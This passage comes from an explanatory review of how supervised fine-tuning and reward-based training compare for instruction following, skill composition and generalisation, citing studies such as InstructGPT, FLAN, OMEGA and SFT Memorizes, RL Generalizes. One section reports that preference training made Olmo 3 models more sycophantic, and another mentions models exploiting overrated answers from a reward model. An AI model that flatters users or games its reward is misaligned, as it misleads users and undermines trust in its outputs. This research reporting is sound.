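The improvement did not extend far beyond the number of skills combined in training. With five held-out skills, the fully tuned LLaMA model got credit for 60% of the requested skills on average, but earned full marks only 2% of the time. If each skill independently had a 60% chance of success, all five would succeed about 8% of the time. The extra conditions on topic, coherence and length may explain part of the difference, and the skills may also have interfered with each other.

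Training examples also matter for the more practical constraints in IFEval. Tülu 3 scored 19 points lower on IFEval when trained without the persona-based data, which included similar constraints, even though the remaining data covered a wide range of ordinary commands.

### Rewards on separate skills

Rewards could in principle help a model combine skills, because a reward for a correct final answer doesn't prescribe the steps for reaching it. Three studies rewarded models for separate skills and then tested combinations of them, and all three found that little carried over to the combinations.

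In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reward-based training on two kinds of mathematics problem, then tested it on problems that needed both skills. The separate skills often improved greatly. For example, accuracy on counting shapes in rotated polygons rose almost 70 percentage points from 13%. But on most combined problems, accuracy rose only about 6 points. The most successful pairs of skills gained 7.5 and 15 points, and replacing either skill with a related one reduced the gain.

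OMEGA's combinations are harder than a simple chain of commands. In one case, the model practised finding the greatest common divisor of whole numbers and the real roots of polynomials. The test was to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, such as x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. The answer is x² + 1, which has no real roots, so finding the real roots of each polynomial would not reveal it. The model had to adapt one of its methods to a new kind of object, which tests mathematical insight more than the ability to follow one command after another. Its accuracy on this combination did not improve.

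*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) used chains that are much easier to break into steps. The models updated data structures, such as lists and search trees. In a single-step problem, the model might have to insert 5 at position 1 of [7, 8, 9], counting from zero, which gives [7, 5, 8, 9]. A multi-step problem might continue by deleting the item at position 0, which gives [5, 8, 9], and then inserting 6 at position 2, which gives [5, 8, 6, 9]. The model received a reward only if the final result was right.

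One version of Qwen3-4B-Instruct was trained on single operations and another on sequences of them, for the same number of training steps. The single-operation version improved only slightly on sequences that repeated one operation, and little or not at all on sequences that alternated insertions and deletions. The sequence-trained version improved clearly on sequences and did about as well as the other on single operations. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the same pattern on mixed sequences.

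The difference was largest when the problem split into branches that the model had to merge later, as in adding up each half of a list and then combining the totals. All versions were almost perfect on the single steps. On the full problems, the accuracy of the version trained on single steps quickly fell to almost zero as length increased. The version trained on full problems did much better, but its accuracy also fell sharply with length.

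He and colleagues explain the weak transfer with an upper limit on the chance of failure. If ε is the error rate on the single-step training problems, then for a task with T steps:

**chance of failing the whole task ≤ C × ε**

C measures how well the single-step problems cover the situations that arise during the task. It is the largest ratio, across all situations, of a situation's probability summed over every step of a run without mistakes to its probability in the single-step training data. If the training data match the task perfectly, C equals the number of steps, T, so a model with a 2% error rate could fail up to 40% of the time over 20 steps.

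The limit is useless when the single-step data covers a situation poorly. Suppose a situation arises once in half of all sequences but makes up only 0.5% of the single-step data. Its ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.005, or 100, so an error rate of 2% no longer rules out failing every time. In branching problems, the model may have several possible next steps at once, which never happens in single-step training, so even a perfect record on single steps guarantees nothing about the whole problem.

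Transfer from sequences to single steps is easier to explain. If a mistake in the first step always ruins the final result, a model that fails 10% of sequences can't fail the first step more than 10% of the time. The theory shows why practice on single steps may not be enough for sequences, but it does not prove that transfer must fail, because a model might handle a new situation correctly without having practised it.

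Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) found similar results in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (ICLR 2026), using 25 functions that change strings of letters. For instance, one removes repeated neighbouring letters and another puts brackets around each letter. The functions have meaningless names such as "func_16", so a model can't guess what they do.

The team first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the functions one by one. It showed the model each definition, collected correct worked answers, and tuned the model on those answers with the definition removed. It then trained the model with rewards. When the rewards covered only single functions, the model reached about 90% on single functions but stayed below 25% when it had to apply two in a row, and scored close to zero with three or more.

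### Rewards on combinations

Yuan and colleagues got very different results when they rewarded the same starting model for applying two functions in a row. It reached 64% on new pairs and 27% on chains of three, although its reward-based training had included no chains that long. The test functions did not appear in this training, so the model could not rely on remembering pairs. Versions trained on pairs, with or without single functions, reached about 15% on chains of four.

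The two models also made different kinds of mistakes. On chains of three, the model rewarded for single functions ignored part of the chain in more than half of its answers and misread the order or structure in more than a third. The model rewarded for pairs never ignored the chain. Most of its wrong answers followed the right sequence but got one of the functions wrong.

Yuan and colleagues take their results as evidence that rewards taught the model a new skill, rather than only making it more likely to choose answers it could already produce. If rewards had only done the latter, giving the original model many attempts should have closed the gap between the two models. The gap closed with one and two functions, but not with longer chains. With five functions, the rewarded model led the original by 4 percentage points on a single attempt and by about 25 points when each had 1,024 attempts.

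Krishnamurthy and colleagues found a case where rewarding combinations did not help. They linked several of the symbol-arithmetic puzzles described earlier, so that the answer to one became a number in the next. One group of models had SFT on single puzzles only, and another also had SFT on linked pairs. Both groups then received rewards for solving three to five linked puzzles. The models that had seen pairs improved substantially, while the others did not improve at all, even though they could solve single puzzles.

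Natural-language questions gave a more favourable result. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions about invented biographies. Some questions needed facts the model had learned during training, others needed facts given in the prompt, and the combined questions needed both. For example, a prompt might name a magazine's new editor and ask for the job of the editor's business partner, which the model had to recall from training.

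Training the model with SFT on each kind of question separately, then with rewards on combined questions, produced large improvements. The improvements extended to questions with relations, such as "advisor", that had not appeared in any training question. When the team left out SFT on either kind, the model did not generalise well. So rewards could teach the model to combine its two sources of facts without SFT on combined questions, provided it could already use each source.

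The table compares the set-ups of the reward experiments.

| Study | Skills taught by SFT first | What earned a reward | Result on combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | None | Two mathematics skills, separately | Mostly about 6 points better, at most 15 |
| He and colleagues | None | Single operations | Little or no improvement |
| He and colleagues | None | Sequences of operations | Clear improvement, smaller on long problems |
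| Yuan and colleagues | Single functions | Single functions | Under 25% on pairs |
| Yuan and colleagues | Single functions | Pairs of functions | 64% on pairs, 27% on chains of three |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Single puzzles | Three to five linked puzzles | No improvement |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Single puzzles and linked pairs | Three to five linked puzzles | Large improvement |
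| Cheng and colleagues | Two kinds of question, separately | Questions needing both | Large improvement |

Rewarding skills separately produced little improvement in every case. Yuan and colleagues suggest that OMEGA found so little transfer because none of its rewards encouraged the model to combine skills. The studies disagree about the effect of rewarding combinations. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no improvement without earlier examples, while Yuan and colleagues saw a large one.

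The difficulty of the first rewarded problems is a likely explanation, since training can reward only answers the model produces. Yuan and colleagues began with pairs, which their model could sometimes solve. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the model already answered 24% to 35% of combined questions correctly before any rewards. Krishnamurthy and colleagues began with chains of three to five puzzles, where a model that had never seen one puzzle linked to another would rarely succeed except by luck. These puzzles have only 11 possible answers, so a random guess is right about 9% of the time, and rewarding it can reinforce faulty reasoning.

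Nobody has tested this explanation directly by rewarding the arithmetic model for linked pairs before moving on to longer chains. Other differences could matter too. Yuan and colleagues used a model with 8 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion, and their notation, which puts one function inside another, is common in the computer code that such models train on. Krishnamurthy and colleagues repeated their 2,048 SFT examples 20 times, which may have fitted the model closely to the form of a single puzzle.

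### SFT and rewards on the same combinations

Some of these studies also used the same kinds of combination for SFT as for reward-based training, which makes the comparison of the two objectives fairer. Yuan and colleagues ran several rounds of SFT on the model's own correct answers to their pairs of functions. This reached only 15% on new pairs, compared with 64% for reward-based training, and never more than 2.6% on chains of three, compared with 27%.

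This is strong evidence that training with rewards works better than SFT on a model's own answers, but it doesn't rule out that SFT would do better with answers from people or stronger models. In the experiments on command chains and writing skills, models tuned on answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 improved on combinations larger than any in their training data.

He and colleagues came closer to testing SFT at its best. They wrote a program that produced complete step-by-step solutions to mixed sequences of insertions and deletions, then compared SFT on these solutions with reward-based training. SFT worked well on problems of the size used in training, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones, where reward-based training did better. However, the solutions followed a fixed template, while the rewarded model could keep its own way of reasoning. Part of the difference may therefore come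 from the style of the solutions rather than the training objective.

The biography experiment shows that the answer depends on what is new in the test. The table gives the percentage of combined questions answered correctly by two versions of the model that had only SFT.

| SFT data | Familiar sequence of relations | New sequence of familiar relations | At least one new relation |
|---|---|---|---|
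| The two kinds of question, separately | 35.2 | 28.2 | 24.1 |
| Combined questions | 90.3 | 76.3 | 18.4 |

After SFT on combined questions, the model handled new combinations of familiar parts fairly well but failed when one of the parts was new. It answered 76.3% of questions that put familiar relations in a new order (middle column). When a part was new (last column), it did worse than a model that had never seen a combined question. Cheng and colleagues conclude that this training mainly teaches a model to memorise. The last column supports that conclusion, but the middle column is evidence against it.

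The order of training mattered as well. Reward-based training led to large gains after SFT on the separate kinds of question, at every amount of data tested, but added almost nothing after SFT on combined questions. Models that started with SFT on separate questions ended up better at questions with new relations. Those that started with SFT on combined questions did slightly better on familiar sequences, but only when more than 70% of the combined questions were used for SFT.

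### From string functions to everyday commands

Most of the evidence for rewards comes from string functions, arithmetic puzzles and list operations, where each task has one correct result that a program can check and the prompt spells out the steps and their order. For an ordinary request, such as a summary in French, many answers are acceptable, the steps are implicit, and no simple program can decide whether the summary is good. To reward such a chain, a developer would need a learned judge or human ratings, both of which make mistakes.

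There is some evidence that the ability to combine steps carries over between artificial tasks. Yuan and colleagues tested their models on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basic Countdown skills through SFT solved 17% of problems with three numbers. After training with rewards for combining string functions, but none for Countdown, the same model solved 35%. With four numbers, it solved only about 6%, and a model that had not learned the basic skills failed completely.

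Transfer to problems in ordinary language was weaker. He and colleagues took models rewarded for sequences of data-structure operations and gave them similar problems written as stories about clinical appointments or travel through a galaxy. Accuracy improved only modestly on these problems, which require a model to first work out which operations are needed.

In a small test closer to practical use, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to turn users' requests into function calls, the structured commands that let a model operate other programs. Training with rewards on requests that needed one call did not carry over well to requests that needed several, while training on requests that needed several produced good results on both. The calls run in parallel, so none depends on another's output, and the test is closer to carrying out a list of commands than a chain.

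In Rufus-Air's full-scale training recipe, the reward-based stage raised the model's IFBench score by 14 points, which is evidence about following joint constraints. Rewards suit requests with joint constraints because a program can check many of the conditions separately. But that stage also gave the model new practice with constraints, and the developers did not report what the same amount of additional SFT would have achieved.

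## How did FLAN compare with human-feedback training on users' real requests?

Ouyang and colleagues compared FLAN-style tuning with InstructGPT's human-feedback training on requests from OpenAI's customers. Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a FLAN-tuned model 78% of the time. However, they also preferred a model trained only on written demonstrations, without rewards, to the FLAN-tuned one, which suggests that much of FLAN's disadvantage came from its training examples.

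### InstructGPT's three stages

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers, rank models' answers and judge the finished systems.

In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on these answers. The contractors also wrote most of the prompts, because early GPT-3 customers rarely phrased their requests as instructions.

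In the second stage, the contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each one provided between 6 and 36 comparisons. OpenAI used them to train a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a score. For each prompt, training minimises:

**loss = −(1/N) × Σ log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))**

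x is the prompt, y₁ is the answer the contractor preferred in a pair, y₂ is the other, and r is the reward model's score. N is the number of pairs, and the sum runs over all of them. The function σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ) turns a difference in scores, d, into a probability.

Suppose someone asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for their career, and a contractor prefers a list of specific suggestions to a vague paragraph. If the reward model scores the list 1.5 and the paragraph 0.5, the difference is 1 and σ(1) is 0.73. The model thus gives the contractor's choice a 73% probability, and the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 27% and the loss 1.31. Training pushes the scores towards the contractor's order. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same loss.

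OpenAI trained reward models on some contractors' rankings and tested them on other contractors' rankings. The models predicted the preferred answer 69.6% of the time, close to the rate of about 73% at which contractors agreed with one another.

In the third stage, the language model wrote answers to about 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely. The full objective is:

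**maximise E[r(x, y) − β log(p(y | x) ÷ p₀(y | x))] + γ E[log p(z)]**

The first average is over customer prompts x and answers y that the model samples. Here p is the probability of an answer under the model being trained, and p₀ is its probability under the SFT model that training started from. The β term penalises the model for drifting from that starting point, which limits how far it can exploit answers that the reward model overrates. OpenAI set β to 0.02.

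If the model becomes 100 times as likely as the SFT model to write the list of career ideas, the penalty is 0.02 × log 100, or 0.09, which lowers the list's score from 1.5 to 1.41. The penalty builds up over long answers. If each of 200 tokens becomes 1.5 times as likely, the penalty reaches 1.62, more than the whole score. Human ratings were poor both when OpenAI removed the penalty and when it made β 100 times larger.

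The γ term rewards the model for continuing to predict ordinary pretraining text, z. OpenAI added it because reinforcement learning had damaged other abilities. GPT-3 scored 38.9 BLEU on zero-shot French-to-English translation, and the score fell to 24.2 without the term and 34.3 with it. The term made little difference to raters' preferences. "InstructGPT" usually refers to the version that includes it.

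### The test against FLAN and T0

OpenAI fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on FLAN's data and, separately, on T0's, using about a million examples of each, so all the systems compared had the same base model. Plain GPT-3 was rated lowest, followed by the T0 and FLAN models, which scored about the same, then the SFT model. InstructGPT was rated highest.

On these requests, GPT-3 with a good few-shot prompt did about as well as the FLAN and T0 models. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for such a prompt, while the FLAN model had been tuned on hundreds of thousands of FLAN examples.

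The table shows what each comparison measures. Its figure for the SFT model against the FLAN model comes from the FLAN model's 29.8% win rate.

| Comparison | Preferred | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model over FLAN model | About 70% | The training examples and how often the model repeats them |
| InstructGPT over SFT model | 73% | Rankings and rewards, but also the prompts and the amount of training |
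| InstructGPT over FLAN model | 78% (± 4) | All of the above |
| InstructGPT over T0 model | 79% (± 4) | All of the above, with T0's data in place of FLAN's |
| InstructGPT over plain GPT-3 | 85% (± 3) | All of InstructGPT's fine-tuning |

Neither model in the first row was trained with rewards; both learned by reproducing given answers. The SFT model also trained on far fewer examples. It went through about 13,000 prompts 16 times, or about 200,000 examples counting repeats, while the chosen FLAN model trained on 896,000.

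The first two gaps are similar in size, but adding them doesn't show exactly how much of the 78% came from data and how much from rewards. If preferences followed the reward model's formula, the odds of 70 to 30 and 73 to 27 would multiply, and InstructGPT would beat the FLAN model about 86% of the time, well above the 78% that OpenAI measured.

The second row doesn't isolate the effect of rewards either. Contractors wrote 89% of the prompts used to train the SFT model, while all the prompts in the reinforcement learning stage and the test came from customers. InstructGPT therefore had more practice with the kind of request used in the test. Reinforcement learning also used about 12 times as much computation as SFT. A closer comparison would train the SFT model on good written answers to the same 31,000 customer prompts, but none of OpenAI's baselines had that training.

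InstructGPT started from an SFT model that, unlike the one in the table, had gone through the demonstrations only twice, with some pretraining text mixed in. This probably matters little, since OpenAI found that results were not very sensitive to the starting model.

### Why FLAN's data was a poor match

Ouyang and colleagues offer two reasons for FLAN's result. The first is that public datasets favour tasks that a program can score, while customers mostly wanted help with other kinds of tasks. The table shows how contractors classified customer prompts, with examples based on ones the researchers wrote to resemble real requests.

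| Kind of request | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended writing | 45.6% | Write a Facebook advertisement aimed at parents |
| Open question answering | 12.4% | Who built the Statue of Liberty? |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% | Suggest ten science fiction books to read next |
| Chat | 8.4% | Continue a conversation as a sarcastic chatbot |
| Rewriting | 6.6% | Make a very formal text more light-hearted |
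| Summarising | 4.2% | Summarise a text for a seven-year-old |
| Classification | 3.5% | Rate how sarcastic a text is and explain why |
| Questions about given material | 2.6% | State the moral of a short story |
| Extraction | 1.9% | List the place names in an article |
| Other | 3.5% | Continue an unfinished sentence |

Writing and brainstorming make up about 57% of users' prompts, while classification and both kinds of question answering make up about 18%. FLAN's data had almost the opposite proportions, although it did include summarisation, translation and some tasks with the input and output swapped, such as writing a review instead of classifying one.

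The second reason is that public datasets have less variety in the kinds of inputs that interest users. FLAN's classification prompts list a few permitted labels, whereas the user in the classification example wants a score from 1 to 10 with an explanation.

OpenAI did not test these reasons separately, but later experiments with supervised tuning support the general point. *Self-Instruct* compares three versions of GPT-3, one tuned on about 50,000 examples from T0's data, one on the same number from Super-NaturalInstructions, and one on instructions that GPT-3 had generated. Human raters judged their answers to 252 requests modelled on users' needs. The model tuned on generated instructions did much better than the other two, even though only 54% of a sample of 200 generated examples were fully valid. It came within 5 percentage points of an early InstructGPT model that the paper describes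 as supervised.

The order was different on held-out benchmark tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, where GPT-3 tuned on that collection scored 49.5 on ROUGE-L and the version tuned on generated instructions scored 39.9. A developer who looked only at the benchmark would have chosen the model that was worse for users. The ratings on the 252 requests call for some caution, however, because the people who wrote the requests also rated the answers, and they belonged to the team that developed the method.

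In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) ran a broader comparison, tuning the same 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 12 datasets without rewards in any run. GPT-4 then compared the tuned models' answers to 805 open-ended requests with an OpenAI model's answers. The table shows five of the datasets.

| Tuning data | Length of answers in the data (Flan = 1) | MMLU score | Open-ended requests won |
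|---|---|---|---|
| Flan 2022, sample | 1 | 50.6 | 3.2% |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 1.2 | 49.7 | 4.2% |
| Dolly, written by people | 2.9 | 45.6 | 13.7% |
| Open Assistant, written by people | 6.8 | 43.3 | 58.1% |
| ShareGPT, users' chats with models | 11.5 | 49.3 | 70.5% |

Flan had the best exam score of the five but did worst on open-ended requests. Training on Open Assistant's conversations instead raised the win rate by 55 percentage points with the same training objective. ShareGPT is weaker evidence about supervised data alone, because its answers were written by chatbots, some of which may have had reward-based training.

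The automatic judge probably exaggerated these differences. Across the models, its verdicts correlated at 0.96 with the number of different tokens in an answer, so it tended to score long, varied text higher. It also rated a 7-billion-parameter model tuned partly on chatbot answers above a 65-billion-parameter model tuned on human-written data that included Flan. When people judged whether individual answers were acceptable, the larger model did better.

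*LIMIT* (2023) describes the same split between open-ended requests and benchmarks. GPT-4 preferred models tuned on the small LIMA dataset, whose answers were longer and often bulleted, while models tuned on data with more conventional tasks did better on standard benchmarks. GPT-4 also preferred the answers of models tuned on both kinds of data to those of models tuned on the conventional data alone. Ouyang and colleagues had suggested that the broadest instruction-following model would train on both.

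### Who judged, and on which prompts

The contractors who judged the final answers came from the same group that wrote the demonstrations and rankings used to train InstructGPT. InstructGPT had therefore been trained on that group's preferences, unlike the FLAN model. As a check, OpenAI hired other raters who had produced no training data, and they also clearly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3. The result therefore probably did not depend on a few people's preferences, although the check did not include the FLAN model.

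The test prompts came from customers whose requests were not in the training data, but those customers had been using an earlier, supervised InstructGPT model. People tend to write requests that suit the system they are using, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. InstructGPT's advantage over GPT-3 was similar on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, but the published comparison on those prompts did not include FLAN.

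The comparison is also limited as evidence of what users in general want. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees, so the group was skewed towards those employees' networks. Over 96% of the prompt data was in English. The raters had not written the requests themselves, so they had to guess what each user wanted.

OpenAI took some care to give FLAN a fair chance. It tried two learning rates and picked the FLAN model that scored highest with the reward model on separate customer prompts. It chose the T0 and SFT models the same way. The FLAN model's reward score stopped improving after about 400,000 examples, so longer training on the same data would probably not have helped. This selection method isn't entirely neutral, because the reward model was trained mostly on rankings of answers from OpenAI's own models and may have been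 less reliable at scoring FLAN's.

The test also used only GPT-3 fine-tuned on the original FLAN data. It did not include Google's own model or the larger Flan 2022 collection.

### Human ratings of Flan-PaLM

Wei and Tay (2022), in *Better Language Models Without Massive Compute*, show cases where PaLM repeats the user's input while Flan-PaLM, the version tuned on the larger collection, answers concisely. Yi Tay's blog post *A New Open Source Flan 20B with UL2* cites a human evaluation in which Flan tuning made models more usable for open-ended requests, including creative ones and requests for explanations. Tay acknowledges that Flan's training tasks are mostly academic, with short answers. Improving on an untuned model is much easier than matching one trained on demonstrations of how to answer users' requests.

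*Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2023) reports more detailed ratings, of answers to 140 health questions of the kind that members of the public ask. The answers came from clinicians, Flan-PaLM and Med-PaLM, a version of Flan-PaLM made without rewards, by prompt tuning on a few examples chosen with clinicians' help. Laypeople rated how well the answers addressed the intent of the question and how helpful they were, and clinicians rated their other qualities.

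| Judgement of the answers | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addressed the intent of the question | 90.8% | 94.4% | 95.9% |
| Helpful | 60.6% | 80.3% | 91.1% |
| Agreed with scientific consensus | 61.9% | 92.6% | 92.9% |
| Left out important information | 47.6% | 15.3% | 11.1% |
| Included inappropriate or incorrect content | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |
| Could lead to harm | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |

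Flan-PaLM usually addressed what the person wanted to know, but almost half of its answers left out something important, which is consistent with its being trained mainly on short answers. A small number of suitable examples corrected most of these omissions, although the share of answers with incorrect content rose slightly. Singhal and colleagues suggest that longer answers omit less but have more room for mistakes. Only one clinician and one layperson rated each answer, and medical questions are a small part of what people ask.

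These ratings are consistent with Longpre and colleagues' view that instruction tuning alone is promising for open-ended requests. But they don't show whether reward-based training would have done better with the same examples.

### SFT and preference training on the same prompts

Later studies held more of the data constant. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that used pairs of answers from models weaker than the one being trained. The model was trained either on the better answer in each pair, using SFT, or on both answers, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. The table shows scores on AlpacaEval, the automatic comparison of chat answers.

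| Model | Before | After SFT on the better answers | After DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 18.7 | 12.3 | 22.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 24.9 | 8.9 | 26.3 |

A simpler experiment explains the difference. The 3-billion-parameter model used an average of 5.9 bold headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered this to 4.4, because the model moved towards the examples. DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings was preferred to one with two raised it to 81.1. The model had learned that more headings were better, and it turned almost every word into a heading. Training on comparisons can therefore teach a model to improve on both answers, but the model may go much too far in the preferred direction.

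These conditions put SFT at a disadvantage because it trained the model to imitate answers worse than its own. DPO could also learn from the rejected answers. Ettinger and colleagues got a similar result for Olmo 3 with preferred answers from a 32-billion-parameter model. More SFT on those answers lowered every benchmark score, while DPO, with weaker answers as the rejected examples, brought large gains. The model had already been through a large SFT stage, so this result shows the value of comparisons after SFT, not as a replacement for it.

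Preference training can also strengthen unwanted behavior. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often Olmo 3 models agreed with users to please them. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through later training with verifiable rewards. The increase was smaller when the preference data contained only pairs judged by a GPT model, so the choice of pairs mattered as well as the training objective.

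In InstructGPT's third stage, the model learned from its own answers, unlike in DPO on a fixed dataset. *Ministral 3* (2026), a report on a family of Mistral models, describes a method closer to InstructGPT's, in which the model writes two answers to each prompt, a reward model ranks them, and DPO trains the model on the ranked answers. The developers found that this matched human preferences significantly better than SFT alone or DPO on fixed answers. Because this step followed SFT, the improvement over SFT alone includes the effect of additional training.

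*RLSR* (Wang, Wong and Belkin, 2025) provides the comparison with the most closely matched data, because it used the same 100,000 prompts and reference answers for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reward-based training. In reward-based training, the model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and an answer earned a higher reward the closer its meaning was to the reference, as measured by a separate language model. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model, the AlpacaEval win rate was 21.0% after SFT, 26.3% after reward-based training, and 30.7% after SFT followed by reward-based training.

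Rewards therefore helped with open-ended requests even when they added no new human judgements. But in a run on a second dataset, the same Qwen model scored 65.2% on a programming test after SFT and 56.7% after training with the same kind of reward. Reward training also takes more computation than SFT because the model writes eight answers per prompt. The five-point gain on AlpacaEval is much smaller than the 55-point difference between training on Flan's data and on Open Assistant's, although the two experiments used different base models and may have scored AlpacaEval differently.

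## Does reward-based training carry over better to unfamiliar tasks?

Reward-based training often carries over better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) when a task changes after training, but how much better depends heavily on the SFT examples. In the best-known experiment, further SFT on one version of a task nearly eliminated a model's ability to handle a slightly different version, while reward-based training improved it. In later studies, SFT matched reward-based training when its examples were more varied and included worked reasoning. Most of this evidence comes from puzzles and other tasks with checkable answers, and the few results on open instructions are mixed.

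### Reasons to expect an advantage

Reward-based training may carry over better to unfamiliar tasks for three reasons. The model practises on the kind of text it will produce in use, including its own mistakes. Training can also penalise particular wrong answers, and it can accept many good answers to the same prompt.

*Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Goldberg, 2023) discusses two arguments for reward-based training, one about varied wording and one about negative feedback. The first is that SFT penalises a model for departing from the prescribed wording, even when the model has already learned another way to express the same thing. Goldberg finds this intuitive but doubts that it matters much, because SFT works well in practice and reward-based training is harder to run.

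The argument from negative feedback comes from learning theory. A learner that sees only demonstrations can settle on a wrong rule that fits all of them if the person who chose them left out important examples. A learner that can try an answer and get truthful feedback that it is wrong can discard the rule. Goldberg considers this part of the reason for using rewards, but gives more weight to an argument about questions the model can't answer, which the next section covers.

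The theory assumes that the learner can ask about any case, which a language model in training can't do. Suppose every demonstration of a card game counts the jack, queen and king as 10. The rules "use the value in the instructions" and "always use 10" both fit all the examples. A model trained with rewards can choose its answers but not its prompts. If its prompts also set the face cards at 10, both rules earn the same reward, so negative feedback can't distinguish between them.

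### A card game and a navigation task

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) ran almost exactly this experiment in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model to combine the numbers on four cards into a formula that equals 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test, the prompt set them at 11, 12 and 13. For example, a queen, a two and two aces make 24 as (10 + 2) × (1 + 1) under the training rule, but the test rule requires a formula such as 12 × 2 × 1 × 1.

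In the second task, the model followed directions through city streets. It learned to choose compass directions, such as "north" or "northeast", and then had to choose relative ones, such as "left" or "slightly right". Both tasks had a text version and an image version.

Both methods started from the same model, which had already received some SFT on the task, and used equal amounts of computation. The table shows results under the changed rules. Card scores are the percentage of games solved, and navigation scores are the percentage of individual steps chosen correctly.

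| Task | Starting model | After more SFT | After rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Reward-based training raised scores in all four cases, and further SFT lowered them in all four. However, most of the difference comes from SFT damaging abilities the model already had. In text navigation, the starting model could already use relative directions. SFT lowered its score by 79.5 points, while reward-based training raised it by 11. The card game is a better test of learning something new because the starting model was weak at it, and there reward-based training added only about 3 points.

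Reward-based training brought larger gains when the task's appearance changed but its rules did not. A model trained on black cards and tested on red ones improved from 23.6% to 41.2% with rewards and fell to 13.7% with SFT. A model trained on routes in New York and tested in other cities improved from 16.7% to 77.8% with rewards and fell to 11.1% with SFT.

In the reward-based method, a program also checked each attempt and added feedback to the prompt before the model tried again. In the text card game, training with ten of these rounds raised the score under the changed rule by 5.99 points, while training with one raised it by only 0.48. The benefit therefore depended on practice in revising answers as well as on the training objective.

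The results also depended on the starting model. When Chu and colleagues used reward training on the card game without any SFT first, every run failed because the model wrote long, unstructured answers that the program couldn't extract a result from. Reward training also failed to restore performance under the new rule when it began from a model that had received too much SFT. The experiment compares two ways of continuing after a moderate amount of SFT, so it doesn't show that rewards can replace SFT.

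A more likely explanation for the result than negative feedback is that SFT overwrote the model's existing ability to read the rule, while rewards left that ability mostly intact. The rewarded model trained only with face cards worth 10, so negative feedback would not have discouraged it from always using 10.

### Better examples for SFT

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) repeated the card game in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. SFT on answers alone failed again when the instructions changed. When told to use 1 for up and 2 for down, the models still answered "up" and "down".

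To see whether the models had lost the skill, the team gave them prompts with the new names for the moves but scored their answers by the old names. The Qwen model solved 98% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles. With renamed moves, it solved none when scored by the new names and 93% when scored by the old ones. It could still play the game, but it ignored a part of the prompt that had never changed during training.

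Lin and colleagues then varied the prompts in the SFT data, using random words for the four moves in Sokoban and different values for the face cards, and defined these in each prompt. They also added worked reasoning before the answers. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved, with Qwen first and Llama second.

| Training | Sokoban, moves renamed with arbitrary symbols | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, face cards worth 11, 12 and 13 | Five cards instead of four |
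|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers only | 0 / 0 | 19 / 8 | 6 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| SFT with varied prompts | 84 / 85 | 9 / 12 | 7 / 6 | 1 / 0 |
| SFT with worked reasoning | 22 / 21 | 28 / 24 | 86 / 86 | 26 / 18 |
| SFT with both | 100 / 99 | 40 / 30 | 89 / 89 | 29 / 23 |
| Rewards, after brief SFT | 55 / 10 | 10 / 2 | 80 / 76 | 22 / 37 |

With both changes, SFT beat reward-based training on every test except five-card games with the Llama model.

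Varied prompts and worked reasoning solved different problems. Varied prompts were enough for renamed moves, and they also helped when face cards were worth 5 or 7. But they helped very little under the original experiment's rule, which uses numbers above 10 that never appeared in training. Worked reasoning produced the improvement there. Lin and colleagues conclude that varied prompts resolve the earlier failures, but that is too strong for this rule.

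The improved SFT also relied on rewards indirectly. The team first trained another Qwen model with rewards on the same puzzles, then used the worked reasoning from only its correct answers as SFT examples. The results show that SFT can teach a general method of solving a puzzle, but not whether anyone could have produced such good examples without rewards.

The reward-trained Llama model was also a weak comparison in Sokoban, where it solved only 43% of puzzles of the kind it had trained on, compared with 99% for the best SFT version. The team chose the version of each model with the best average score on the tests themselves, so all the scores are somewhat inflated.

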